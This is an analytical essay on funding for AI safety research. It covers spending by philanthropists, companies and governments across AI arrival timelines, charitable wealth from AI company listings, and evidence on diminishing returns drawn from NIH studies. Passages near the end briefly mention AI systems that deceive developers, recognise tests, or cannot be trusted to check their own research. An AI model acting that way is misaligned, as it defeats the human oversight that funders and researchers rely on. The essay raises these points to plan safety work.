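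Estimates of company spending on safety are mostly guesswork. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at one of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at another. At a company with 5,300 employees, the size of Anthropic in late 2026, 5% would be 265 people. Berger wrote in his letter that safety staff at the big companies can earn millions of dollars a year. At just $1 million each, 265 people would cost $265 million a year before any spending on computers, about as much as Coefficient Giving's grantees received in 2025 under the assumption above. Arb Research's percentages also leave out AI systems. If those systems do a growing share of the research, far more work could get done in the last months before an early arrival than the number of employees suggests.

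Governments employ fewer people. Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation together had about 135 staff in the 2025 count. At a guessed $300,000 per person for pay and other costs, they would cost about $40 million a year. Some of these staff work on general regulation, which may or may not help in a given scenario. Berger said in an interview that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

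None of these counts divides people or money by when AI might arrive. People who compare short and long timelines have said that how the safety community splits its effort between them still needs to be analyzed, and there appears to be no published measurement. A funder who says that short timelines are crowded, or that long ones are neglected, is relying on an impression of who works on what.

### The new wealth from AI companies

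Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes in detail three channels through which the listing could lead to charitable giving. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on November 23. By one estimate, which assumes a price of $95 a share, employees have pledged another $23 billion in stock and Anthropic would add about $53 billion to match their gifts. The company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price.

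Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Employees can also put their gifts into donor-advised funds, which hold donations until the donor recommends a charity. The law sets no minimum for how much these funds pay out each year. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. The founders' pledges are the least certain because they are, in the words of Anthropic's stock market filing, "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

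The sums also change with the share price. Canelakes calculated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share on November 19 and $144 billion at the close of trading four days later. The $12 billion drop is about twelve times Coefficient Giving's expected commitments to AI safety for the year.

It is also unclear whether much of the money will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company's safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company because it has commercial as well as public value. It suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund could do all of this without adding anything to AI safety research.

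Anthropic's gifts so far support the same conclusion. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million to placing early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. Only that last gift, about 9% of the $440 million, is clearly for something close to AI safety, and it pays for political advocacy. Four gifts are too few to predict how a $74 billion fund will be spent, but they give no reason to assume most of it will go to safety.

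Employees may have other priorities too. Pollard (2026) found that nonprofits in global health and animal welfare were preparing for employees' donations, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Fortune (2026) reported that a campaign against factory farming had raised $2.3 million, and that two people behind it were holding dinners for staff at AI companies. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes, though he expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors give more urgently.

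The other large source is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Berger told Smith that one of the foundation's main areas is AI resilience, which Coefficient Giving also funds, so at least some of the foundation's money should go to work that belongs in the count. The value of the stake doesn't show how much the foundation will spend on that work or how soon.

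Berger estimated that AI wealth could bring about $40 billion a year in new giving to all causes. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American philanthropy. The estimate assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and that donors spend 10% of their charitable assets each year. It rests on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the new charitable assets at about $370 billion. Those assets presumably include much of the money from Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding the pledges to Berger's estimate would count much of that money twice. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that the $40 billion is a projection and nobody has committed to it.

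The share that will reach AI safety is close to unknown. At 1%, the field would gain $400 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. At 10%, it would gain $4 billion a year, and the new donors would provide most of the field's philanthropic money. About a third of Coefficient Giving's giving in 2025 went to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, but its main donors have supported AI safety for a decade and are probably unusual. When Smith asked how big Coefficient Giving was likely to become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because the donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

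How much the founders' pledge would add to AI safety funding depends heavily on the share of payments that goes to AI safety, which is unknown. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the founders keep the pledge, and that they would then pay out 10% of the $112 billion each year. If 5% of the payments went to AI safety, the expected contribution would be $280 million a year. It would be $56 million at 1% and $1.1 billion at 20%. More precise figures for the stock price or the payout rate would barely narrow that range.

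The discount should also differ between scenarios. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, most of the new money will arrive too late to hire people and finish projects. If AI arrives in the early 2030s, there will be time to spend the money, and AI companies' shares may be worth even more by then. If progress stalls and AI arrives in the 2040s, the shares may fall long before the founders have given them away. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' market value. A pledge in Anthropic stock is therefore probably worth less to the late scenario than its present value suggests. A later section discusses whether funders should spend more before the new money arrives.

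### A sample count

The tables below apply the method to the early, middle and late scenarios from the previous section, in which AI arrives at the start of 2029, 2036 and 2046 respectively. An asterisk marks a guess. The $675 million for Coefficient Giving is based on its published commitments but relies on the two-year payment schedule assumed above. The company figure assumes 500 people at $1 million each, and the government figure assumes 135 people at $300,000 each. The scenario columns show how useful each group's current work would be in that scenario, on the scale from 0 to 1.

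| Who pays | Spending in 2026 ($ million) | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 675* | 0.8* | 0.6* | 0.4* |
| Other philanthropic funders | 200* | 0.8* | 0.6* | 0.4* |
| AI companies | 500* | 0.8* | 0.3* | 0.1* |
| Governments | 40* | 0.75* | 0.75* | 0.5* |

Multiplying each fraction by the spending beside it gives $1,130 million of relevant work for the early scenario in 2026, $705 million for the middle one and $420 million for the late one. These add up to more than the $1,415 million spent, because many projects help in several scenarios. In this snapshot, the early scenario gets 2.7 times as much as the late one.

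The second table adds the work that people will do before AI arrives. It assumes that the same groups keep spending $1,415 million a year, and that from 2027 on their work is 80% relevant to the early scenario, 60% to the middle one and 50% to the late one. New AI wealth adds $400 million a year from 2028, with the same relevance percentages. The $400 million is 2% of Berger's $40 billion, halved to allow for money that never arrives.

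| Relevant spending before AI arrives ($ million) | Early (2029) | Middle (2036) | Late (2046) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in 2026 | 1,130* | 705* | 420* |
| Later work by the same groups | 2,260* | 7,640* | 13,440* |
| New AI wealth | 320* | 1,920* | 3,600* |
| Total | 3,710* | 10,265* | 17,460* |

The order is now reversed, and late arrival gets 4.7 times as much preparation as early arrival. If 10% of the new wealth went to AI safety instead of 2%, the ratio would rise to 6.4. It would rise further if the other groups' spending grew.

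The reversal depends on people in the 2030s and 2040s doing work that suits a late arrival. If their work were only 10% relevant to a late arrival, perhaps because each new AI system led them to prepare for arrival within a year or two, the late scenario's total would fall to about $3,830 million, almost the same as the early one's.

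## Estimating how returns change as funding grows

In the sample count, late arrival gets 4.7 times as much preparation as early arrival. If η = 1, a dollar buys 4.7 times as much progress on early arrival as on late arrival, before adjusting for the scenarios' weights. With η = 0.5 the ratio is about 2.2, and with η = 2 it is about 22. There seems to be no measurement of η for AI safety, so funders have to base their value on theory, their own grant records or older fields of science. They also need a value to decide how fast to spend, which Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer have modeled and a later section discusses.

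### Why doubled funding might halve the value of the next dollar

The usual rule of thumb is η = 1. Cotton-Barratt's argument for it starts by assuming we don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose the solution could cost anything from $1 million to about $1 billion, and each doubling of spending within that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Going from $1 million to $1,024 million takes ten doublings, so each adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, but the first costs $1 million and the last costs $512 million. The chance of success added per dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

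Cotton-Barratt extended this argument from single problems to whole fields. Suppose the problems in a field range widely in difficulty, with about as many costing $1–10 million as $10–100 million, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. The two groups then yield about the same total benefit, but the second costs ten times as much. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly as much benefit as the previous one, and the same is true of each doubling. Cotton-Barratt called this the law of logarithmic returns.

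Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modeled the opposite extreme, in which they work on every problem at once with equal effort. His spreadsheet had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to η of about 0.5. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, or η of about 0.9. Returns fall more slowly in this model because researchers move to the problems that remain, so each gets more attention. He doubted that this happens much in practice, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it answers.

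*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites evidence for the law from data on drug approvals, historical research progress and experience curves, which track how a product's cost falls as manufacturers make more of it. These are mostly long-run patterns in areas with many separate problems.

AI safety fits the assumptions less well. Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can fail when a field is new, and he excluded fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next best. A dependable way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its developers might be worth more than the next ten results combined. For a field like that, he recommended going back to the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty. That model also gives η = 1, but only for the chance of success as estimated in advance, and actual progress would come in one jump.

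Neither version includes time. A billion dollars spent over twenty years is at the same point on the curve as a billion spent in one year, although nobody would expect the two to achieve the same amount.

### Using a funder's own ranking

A funder with enough proposals can estimate η directly. It sorts the proposals for one scenario from best to worst, then notes how much good the next grant would do at different levels of total spending. Suppose the next grant would do 10 units of good per million dollars after the first $50 million, and 6 units after the first $100 million. Then

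η = ln(10 ÷ 6) ÷ ln(100 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.74

This treats the funder as the only one in the field. If others already spend $200 million on the same scenario, total spending has risen only from $250 million to $300 million, and the same list of proposals gives η of about 2.8. A funder who ignores other funders' money will therefore greatly underestimate how quickly returns fall.

Errors in scoring make a ranking look too steep. Some proposals rank at the top or bottom because evaluators overrated or underrated them, so the true gap between top and bottom is smaller than the gap in scores. If half of the variation in scores is error, the estimate of 0.74 should shrink to roughly 0.37. The list also leaves out projects that nobody proposed because no money was available, which makes the curve look steeper. On the other hand, the curve looks too flat because every proposal assumes today's salaries, which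 will rise if all the grants go ahead.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has had scientists score proposals for decades, so researchers can compare the scores with results. Sampat's *Taking Stock* reviews this work. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that grants with better scores produced more papers, more highly cited papers and more patents, even after accounting for the applicants' prestige. Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that scores were less useful within the narrow range near the funding cutoff, which is the range that matters when a funder decides where the last dollar should go.

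Evidence from new drugs also suggests that low-ranked grants can be valuable. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy and three colleagues took the lowest-scoring 40% of NIH funding from 1980 to 2007 and looked for links to drugs approved since 2000. More than half of the drugs had a patent citing at least one paper from those grants. A single citation doesn't prove that a drug depended on the grant, and the low-scoring grants supplied at least a quarter of the cited papers for only about 12% of the drugs. But so many links would be surprising if grant quality fell steeply with rank.

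AI safety funders have fewer grants to rank and no agreed measure of success. Their rankings can still show which proposals are clearly worse, but probably not whether η is 0.5 or 1.

### When medical research suddenly got more money

In February 2009, as part of an economic stimulus, Congress gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of its normal budget of $25–30 billion a year. Some of the extra money went to about 4,500 projects that reviewers had judged worth supporting but that had missed the funding cutoff. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these projects with those that the regular budget had paid for.

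The rescued projects' papers had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to be among the top 5% most cited. But the rescued projects were no more likely than the others to produce nothing.

The study compares an average regular grant with grants near the margin, which gives a rough value of η. If marginal returns follow x^(−η), with η below 1, the marginal return is 1 − η times the average return, so a drop of 13.8% implies η of about 0.14. Returns that fall this slowly would justify putting nearly all the money into the scenario with the highest weight.

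That figure is almost certainly too low for AI safety. The NIH had thousands of approved proposals waiting from scientists who already had laboratories. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (Wahls, 2018) notes that only about a quarter of applicants get money each year, and that about 60,000 got none over a five-year period ending in 2015. AI safety has no comparable reserve of experienced applicants. Citation counts also don't account for duplicated work, since two papers with the same finding can both be cited often.

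The earlier and larger expansion of the NIH went less smoothly. Between 1998 and 2003 its budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of roughly 70% after inflation. *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) studied scientists who won their first major NIH grant before the expansion or toward the end of it. It matched each group with similar scientists who hadn't yet won one, 14,547 people in total. In the five years after the award, the later winners published 14% fewer papers than the earlier ones, with 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty.

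Grants had also grown by about 16%, and once Lerchenmueller adjusted for this, papers and citations fell by about 20%. If other grants followed the same pattern, η would be about 0.3 to 0.4. He found little sign that the NIH had started choosing worse projects. The decline was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists as among the rest, and he concluded that the strongest researchers had moved to safer and more ordinary work when money became easier to get.

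The same thing could happen in AI safety if a good researcher can get a grant for one more study using a familiar method. Whether it does may depend on the terms of the grants. Sampat describes a comparison of NIH scientists with similar scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives longer grants and lets people change their plans. The institute's scientists produced more novel and highly cited papers, but also more flops. A funder willing to accept flops might see less of the decline that Lerchenmueller found.

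The speed of the expansion also caused problems. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, called the expansion's effects "mixed, at best". The NIH was under pressure to spend each year's money quickly, and universities hired many young researchers on salaries that depended on grants. When the budget stopped growing, this larger group had to compete for it. Freeman and Van Reenen, in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, also concluded that the rapid rise and subsequent slowdown caused substantial adjustment problems.

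The NIH's budget took five years to double, while Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments doubled in 2025. Returns probably fall faster when funding doubles in a year than when it doubles over a decade, because a decade is long enough to train people and start organizations. A funder planning for early arrival should therefore assume a higher η than one planning for late arrival.

A return that has fallen can still be high. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates that US government research outside defense returned 140–210% over the postwar period, while the NIH's annual budget grew from $3.4 million to tens of billions of dollars. A funder who knows η still needs separate evidence on how valuable a dollar was before funding grew.

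### Higher pay for the same researchers

The studies of grant quality leave out most of the effect of rising pay. Goolsbee concluded that this effect may make conventional estimates of what government research money achieves 30 to 50% too high. A quarter to a third of the apparent benefit may therefore be higher pay for work that would have happened anyway.

A short formula combines pay with the falling value of extra researchers. Let h be the curvature for people, so that the value of one more researcher is proportional to the size of the workforce raised to the power −h. Let a be the percentage by which the workforce grows when spending grows by 1%. Then the curvature for money is

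η = 1 − a × (1 − h)

In the hypothetical field described earlier, 50% more money bought only 10% more researchers, so a is about 0.24. If h is 0.14, the figure from the stimulus grants, then η is about 0.8. If the workforce responded more strongly, with a = 0.5, η would be about 0.57. So returns to money can fall steeply even in a field with many good projects waiting, because too few people can carry them out.

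If h = 1, however, η is also 1 for any value of a. Returns to people are then logarithmic, so rising pay makes every dollar less effective by the same proportion, and doubling spending still halves the value of the next dollar.

Rising pay affects the choice between scenarios when they need different workers. In Goolsbee's data, wages rose most for specialists in defense-related work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers didn't get the raises. If preparing for early and late AI requires the same machine learning researchers, heavy funding for the early scenario raises the cost of preparing for both. If late-arrival work instead needs mathematicians whom nobody else in AI is trying to hire, their pay stays low and the neglected late scenario becomes a better buy.

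### Large fields and large grants

Even when more money produces more research, other researchers may not be able to absorb it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. They used a measure of disruption that is positive when a paper tends to displace earlier work and negative when it tends to build on that work. They estimated that 49% of papers would be disruptive in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, 27% in a field publishing 10,000, and 13% in a field publishing 100,000.

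The number of disruptive papers still grows with field size, from about 490 to 2,700 to 13,000, which fits an η of roughly 0.3. Returns diminish faster for the papers that matter most. Papers in the top 5% for disruption across all fields made up 8.8% of output in the smallest of these fields, 3.6% in the middle one and 0.6% in the largest, or about 88, 360 and 600 papers a year. The first 9,000 additional papers bring about 270 more highly disruptive ones, and the next 90,000 bring only about 240 more. Each tenfold increase in total papers adds roughly the same number of highly disruptive ones, much as Cotton-Barratt's law predicts.

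Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers rely on famous papers, and that new ideas arriving together crowd each other out. They found an effect of field size that the passage of time didn't explain, but they couldn't rule out other causes. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, because a paper that confirms an important safety method may be very valuable without disrupting earlier work.

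With about 600 technical staff in 2025, AI safety is closer to the small end of this range, so overcrowded journals are probably a minor reason for falling returns so far. Crowding within a single topic is a bigger concern for a funder, because a few dozen researchers may be reading and extending the same few papers.

Returns fall fastest when more money goes to the same people. Wahls drew on two NIH studies of how output changes with funding per lead scientist. The return on an extra dollar peaked at about $400,000 a year per scientist and at $800,000 was 25–40% of the peak, which corresponds to η between about 1.3 and 2. A scientist's first standard grant yielded about five papers, while a third grant of the same size added about one.

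Wahls was arguing for a cap on funding per scientist, and expensive kinds of research may explain part of the pattern. Still, comparing these values with the 0.14 from the stimulus grants shows that spreading money over thousands of new projects reduced quality slightly, while concentrating it on individual scientists reduced it a lot. In AI safety, returns on the same $100 million could fall slowly or quickly, depending on whether it reaches capable people who have no funding yet or enlarges a few well-known organizations.

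### Paying people to change direction

Neglected scenarios often need researchers who currently work on something else. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH data to study how scientists responded when the agency offered money for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction required substantial funding. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a "qualitatively small" move required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

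The published version adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, whose better work may more than offset the cost. Myers's findings are therefore not a general reason to avoid directing research. But $10 million moved from a crowded topic to a neglected one may not immediately buy the same amount of research there.

Many AI safety researchers are early in their careers and depend on one or two grants, so they may change topics for less money than an established professor would. Persuading someone with a very high salary at an AI company to switch could cost more. A funder with ten or fifteen years can avoid much of this expense by training newcomers in the neglected topic from the start.

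### When returns rise

The first money spent on a neglected scenario can also achieve less than the money that follows. In the NIH data that Wahls discusses, an extra dollar brought the same return at $200,000 a year as at $800,000, and both returns were below the peak. He presumes that poorly funded laboratories have too few people to be productive.

Other evidence for a minimum size is weaker. *Big Science vs. Little Science* reports a possible threshold among Canadian scientists at $16,000–25,000 a year, below which extra money made no difference, but the data were too sparse to confirm it. Most of the studies reviewed in *Research groups* found that papers per member either stayed flat or fell as groups grew, and claims of an ideal size had little statistical support. Ordinary academic science seems to need only a modest sum to get started.

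Starting costs can be much higher for an organization that trains or tests large AI models. Suppose a new one must spend $3 million a year on computers, security and management before it runs its first experiment, and each further million produces 4 units of good. The first million achieves nothing, so a funder who judged each million separately would reject the project. With $9 million, the organization produces 24 units, or about 2.7 per million. If the best alternative produces 2 units per million, the $9 million grant is the better choice, but a $4 million grant would be worse than the alternative because it produces only 1 unit per million. The funder therefore has to compare the whole grant with what the same amount would do elsewhere.

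Returns can also rise when a project needs several inputs at once. A laboratory with enough researchers for ten experiments a month but enough computing power for only four gains nothing by hiring more researchers. Adding computing power could raise its output from four experiments a month to ten.

The inputs are often partial substitutes. Suppose progress equals the square root of (researchers × computing power). Doubling only the number of researchers raises progress by 41% and cuts the value of the next researcher by 29%, so returns to hiring fall with η = 0.5. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, so returns to funding both together don't fall. A funder who estimates η from salary grants alone will underestimate how much progress a balanced expansion could produce.

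When marginal returns rise with spending, following the rule of equal marginal returns can lead to the worst possible split. Suppose a budget of 10 is divided between two scenarios, and the good done in each is the square of the spending. An even split gives 5² + 5² = 50. It satisfies the rule, because the marginal return is twice the spending, which is 10 in each scenario. But moving money in either direction does more good. A split of 6 and 4 gives 52, and a split of 10 and 0 gives 100.

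After finding a split with equal marginal returns, the funder can check for this by working out what would happen if it moved a large sum each way, or gave each scenario nothing. If a large move looks better than a small one, some scenario is probably still below its efficient size. It is usually best to fund that scenario well past its starting costs or not fund it yet. The squared pattern doesn't last long in any field, and the ordinary rule applies again once the field's basic teams and equipment are in place.

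### Buying research from AI

If a shortage of skilled people causes much of the fall in returns, AI systems that can do the research might end that shortage. Forethought argues that paying for AI workers could be far easier to scale than hiring humans. Once one system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without searching for or interviewing candidates.

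In the formula for pay, this means *a* rises toward 1, because the workforce grows in step with the budget. With *h* = 0.14, *η* would then fall from about 0.8 to 0.14. Until other limits took over, a billionaire could buy a lot of useful research on a neglected scenario without driving up its price.

But the benefit depends heavily on h. If returns to labor are logarithmic, η stays at 1 however many AI workers a funder can hire. Each dollar buys more than before, and scarce staff no longer cause diminishing returns, but the workers still use up the best ideas first, and doubling their number still halves the value of adding another worker.

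Timing also limits the effect. Forethought expects the opportunity mainly if AI arrives later and improves more gradually, because people would then have a long time with human-level AI workers they can control. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, there may be little time to use them before far more capable systems appear. So AI labor is a better reason to expect slowly falling returns in the middle and late scenarios than in the early one.

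Evidence published in 2026 suggests that AI already makes papers much easier to produce. In January, James Evans, the co-author of the study of large fields, and other colleagues published an analysis in *Nature* of 41 million papers. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports that scientists who wrote papers with AI published over three times as many as those who didn't, and advanced faster in their careers. But the AI tools favored established fields over new ideas.

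Prolific scientists may adopt AI sooner, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference. Tripling the number of papers also doesn't triple progress. If every field published at that rate, readers would face the overload that Chu and Evans describe, and the extra papers would be concentrated on topics that already have plenty. Cheap research that drifts toward popular topics solves only part of the problem for a funder trying to support a neglected scenario.

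Someone must also check the results. Suppose a typical project takes 80 hours of research and 20 hours of human review. If AI does all of the research at negligible cost, the same people can complete five times as many projects by spending all their time on review. Beyond that point, more AI workers only add to the projects waiting for review. If AI also does half of the review, the maximum rises to ten times the original output. Returns to AI labor would fall very little until the reviewers were fully busy, and then steeply.

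This ceiling is higher for some kinds of safety work than for others. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, and engineers can rerun an experiment. It's harder to judge whether the proof's assumptions match the real system, or whether a test that catches deception in today's models would catch it in a model that recognizes the test. AI can help with these judgments too. But much of AI safety exists because advanced systems may be untrustworthy, and having those systems approve their own research wouldn't settle whether they can be trusted.

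Developers could save a lot of human time by using weaker models that they trust to check stronger ones. Forethought expects such methods to work less well when capabilities rise quickly, because the gap between the checker and the system it checks grows too fast. Funders face a smaller version of this problem, since AI can help applicants write ten times as many proposals, and the few dozen people who investigate AI safety grants would have to rely on AI to sort them.

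Computing power may also become scarce just when AI workers become most useful. Every AI company would want to run as many of them as possible, and chip factories take years to build. A philanthropist would be bidding against those companies, so part of the extra money would go into higher prices for computing power, just as part of it went into higher wages for the scientists Goolsbee studied.

An η of 0.5 or lower is reasonable for research that machines can check easily, if the scenario includes several years of controllable AI workers. The arrival of AI workers is a weak reason to set η below 1 for work that relies on a few trusted people.

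### Deciding without knowing η

For a field growing at a moderate pace, η = 1 is a sensible starting point. It is higher than the NIH estimates of grant quality alone, which leave out pay and duplication, and lower than the values for individual scientists who already have large grants. A value near 0.5 suits a scenario with many capable people waiting for money, while a value near 2 suits a sudden rush of funding into a few established organizations.

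Funders often don't need to settle on one. For any two scenarios, they can calculate the curvature at which the next dollar does equal good in both:

break-even η = ln(ratio of weights) ÷ ln(ratio of spending)

In the flooded field from the three-scenario example, early arrival has twice the weight of the middle scenario and 6.7 times the money, so the break-even η is about 0.37. A funder who is confident that η is above 0.4 can prefer the middle scenario without a more precise estimate. Early arrival has six times the weight of late arrival and 20 times the money, so the break-even η for that pair is 0.60. The middle and late scenarios break even at 1, so the choice between them depends on whether η is above or below 1, which is uncertain.

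Comparing whole plans at η = 0.5, 1 and 2 is useful for a large gift. The table shows ways a foundation might add $100 million to the flooded field, where the early, middle and late scenarios already have $2,000 million, $300 million and $100 million. Each figure is the good a plan does, as a percentage of the good the best possible division would do at the same η.

| Use of the $100 million | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
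|---|---|---|---|
| All to early | 82% | 33% | 3% |
| All to middle | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| All to late | 52% | 78% | 99% |
| $75 million to middle, $25 million to late | 91% | 100% | 79% |
| $50 million to middle, $50 million to late | 80% | 97% | 94% |

Giving everything to early arrival is never the best plan, and at η = 2 it wastes nearly all the money. Funding only middle arrival or only late arrival achieves nearly all the possible good at one end of the range but loses about half of it at the other. Both mixed plans achieve at least 79% of the possible good across the range. A foundation that thinks η is probably low could choose the 75/25 split, and one that worries about a sudden shortage of staff could divide the money evenly.

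The weights are also uncertain, so the same test should include them. If doubling the weight of late arrival changes the decision but moving η from 0.5 to 2 doesn't, the funder should spend its time improving forecasts rather than estimating the shape of the curve.

A large funder could also learn about η by deliberately running the experiment that the stimulus created by accident. It could fund a random sample of proposals just below its funding bar. A few years later, reviewers who don't know which proposals were below the bar could compare them with those just above it. Sampat has urged the NIH to run more experiments of this kind. In AI safety, the sample would be small and the results hard to score, and if AI arrives within three years, the answer will come too late to help with the early scenario.

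## Signs that a field is saturated, and what they show in AI safety

A field is saturated when more money would achieve much less in it than elsewhere. Funders can't observe this directly, and testing it by funding proposals just below the bar would take years, so they usually judge by outward signs. Most of these signs also appear in fields that could use far more money but lack something else, such as experienced staff or people to read proposals.

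| Sign | What else could produce it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest funded grants get worse | Evaluators are rushed or are deliberately taking more risks | Whether a slower review would pick the same grants |
| Pay rises for the same work | Companies want the same people | Whether pay also rises where philanthropists give little |
| Money stays unspent | Evaluators are scarce, donors can't sell their shares yet, or funders are saving on purpose | Whether good proposals are waiting |
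| Proposals wait a long time | Evaluators are scarce, or weak applications have flooded in | How good the proposals at the back of the queue are |
| Papers duplicate one another | Teams are checking important results or don't know about each other | Whether the later papers changed anyone's confidence |
| Trained applicants outnumber posts | Supervisors are scarce, hiring is slow, or the training doesn't fit the jobs | Whether employers would hire more people if they had more money |

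### The weakest funded grants

The most direct sign of saturation is that the weakest grants get worse, because those grants show what the last dollar bought. In global health, for example, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post from July 2026, quotes the funder's admission that the marginal cost-effectiveness of money directed by GiveWell "will be lower than it has been in the past couple of years".

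No AI safety funder seems to have said anything similar, and the main published evidence points the other way. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. The organization later put the totals at $46 million and $157 million. The team had tripled its headcount, and Mendel wrote that the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed "about the same". This means the team had funded about three times as much excellent work and marginal work as before. At least one later essay credits this claim to Hazell, whose own essay on grantmaking cites Mendel's post.

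The team was judging its own grants, and Mendel published no method or scores. The post was also a recruitment appeal. Many of the 2025 grants were less than a year old, so the team must have judged them largely on expected results.

Even an accurate judgment would be weaker evidence about η than it seems. Suppose the return on the team's last dollar had fallen by 20%, which informal judgment could easily miss. If the team were the only funder, a 20% fall while spending rose 3.5-fold would mean η of about 0.18. But if everyone else spent $300 million on technical safety in both years, total spending would have risen only from $340 million to $440 million, and the same fall would mean η of about 0.9. A return that seems unchanged is therefore compatible with quite different values of η, unless someone can measure it precisely.

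Funding opportunities may also have improved as funding grew. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that AI progress has given safety researchers new tools and greatly increased the number of qualified people interested in the work. If good proposals increase as fast as funding, returns can stay level from year to year, even though doubling the budget within a single year would lower them.

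Another explanation is how the team grew. A colleague replied to Mendel that without him the team would probably have made fewer and less effective grants in interpretability and theory, which the colleague knew much less about. The colleague thought the team was probably neglecting more areas of similar size for lack of staff. So some of the extra money went to the best projects in new areas instead of weaker projects in areas the team already funded. That can continue as long as the team finds new areas and people who understand them.

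Evaluators can also improve the proposals they receive. The researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing power, and after several conversations Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something more ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that develops methods for proving that software is correct. This is one success chosen for a recruitment post, but it shows that the applications a funder has now aren't a full list of what money could do.

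Mendel's comparison does not cover the growth in 2026, when Coefficient Giving also began making decisions faster. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to set up a safety institute. Faster decisions mean excellent projects wait less, but they leave less time to notice if the weakest grants are getting worse.

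### Pay, queues and unspent money

Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more salary money to compete for top staff. That would raise pay for safety research even if philanthropists were its only funders. But AI companies also compete for these people, so some of the rise in pay would happen even if philanthropists gave nothing. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers and, at leading AI companies, more than $30 million for stars and around $1 million for many of their colleagues.

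For a funder deciding where to give today, the level of pay matters more than why it rose. If a safety engineer costs $600,000 a year and a policy analyst $150,000, the engineer has to do four times as much good to be worth hiring first. The reason for the rise matters more for predicting future pay, because a funder that is driving up pay can slow the rise by giving less, while a funder bidding against AI companies can't.

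Unspent money is harder to interpret. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for 11 funders, which total about $550 million in 2025 and about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another. Still, the funders other than Coefficient Giving account for about $790 million of the 2026 total, far more than the $200 million guessed in the sample count above. Using $790 million in that count would raise all three of its totals, but late arrival would still get about 4.5 times as much preparation as early arrival.

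The number of evaluators is growing more slowly than funding. Mendel's team had only three grant investigators in late 2025, or nearly $50 million in grants per investigator. In March 2026, Hazell spent 20 minutes on a low-confidence estimate that there were 30 to 60 investigators worldwide, and he thought a broader count that included program leaders and advisers might reach 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people investigated the whole $1.8 billion, each would be responsible for $30–60 million, compared with $9–18 million at 2025 spending levels. The bulletin lists only two AI safety staff at the OpenAI Foundation and forecasts that the foundation will give about $250 million to the field in 2026.

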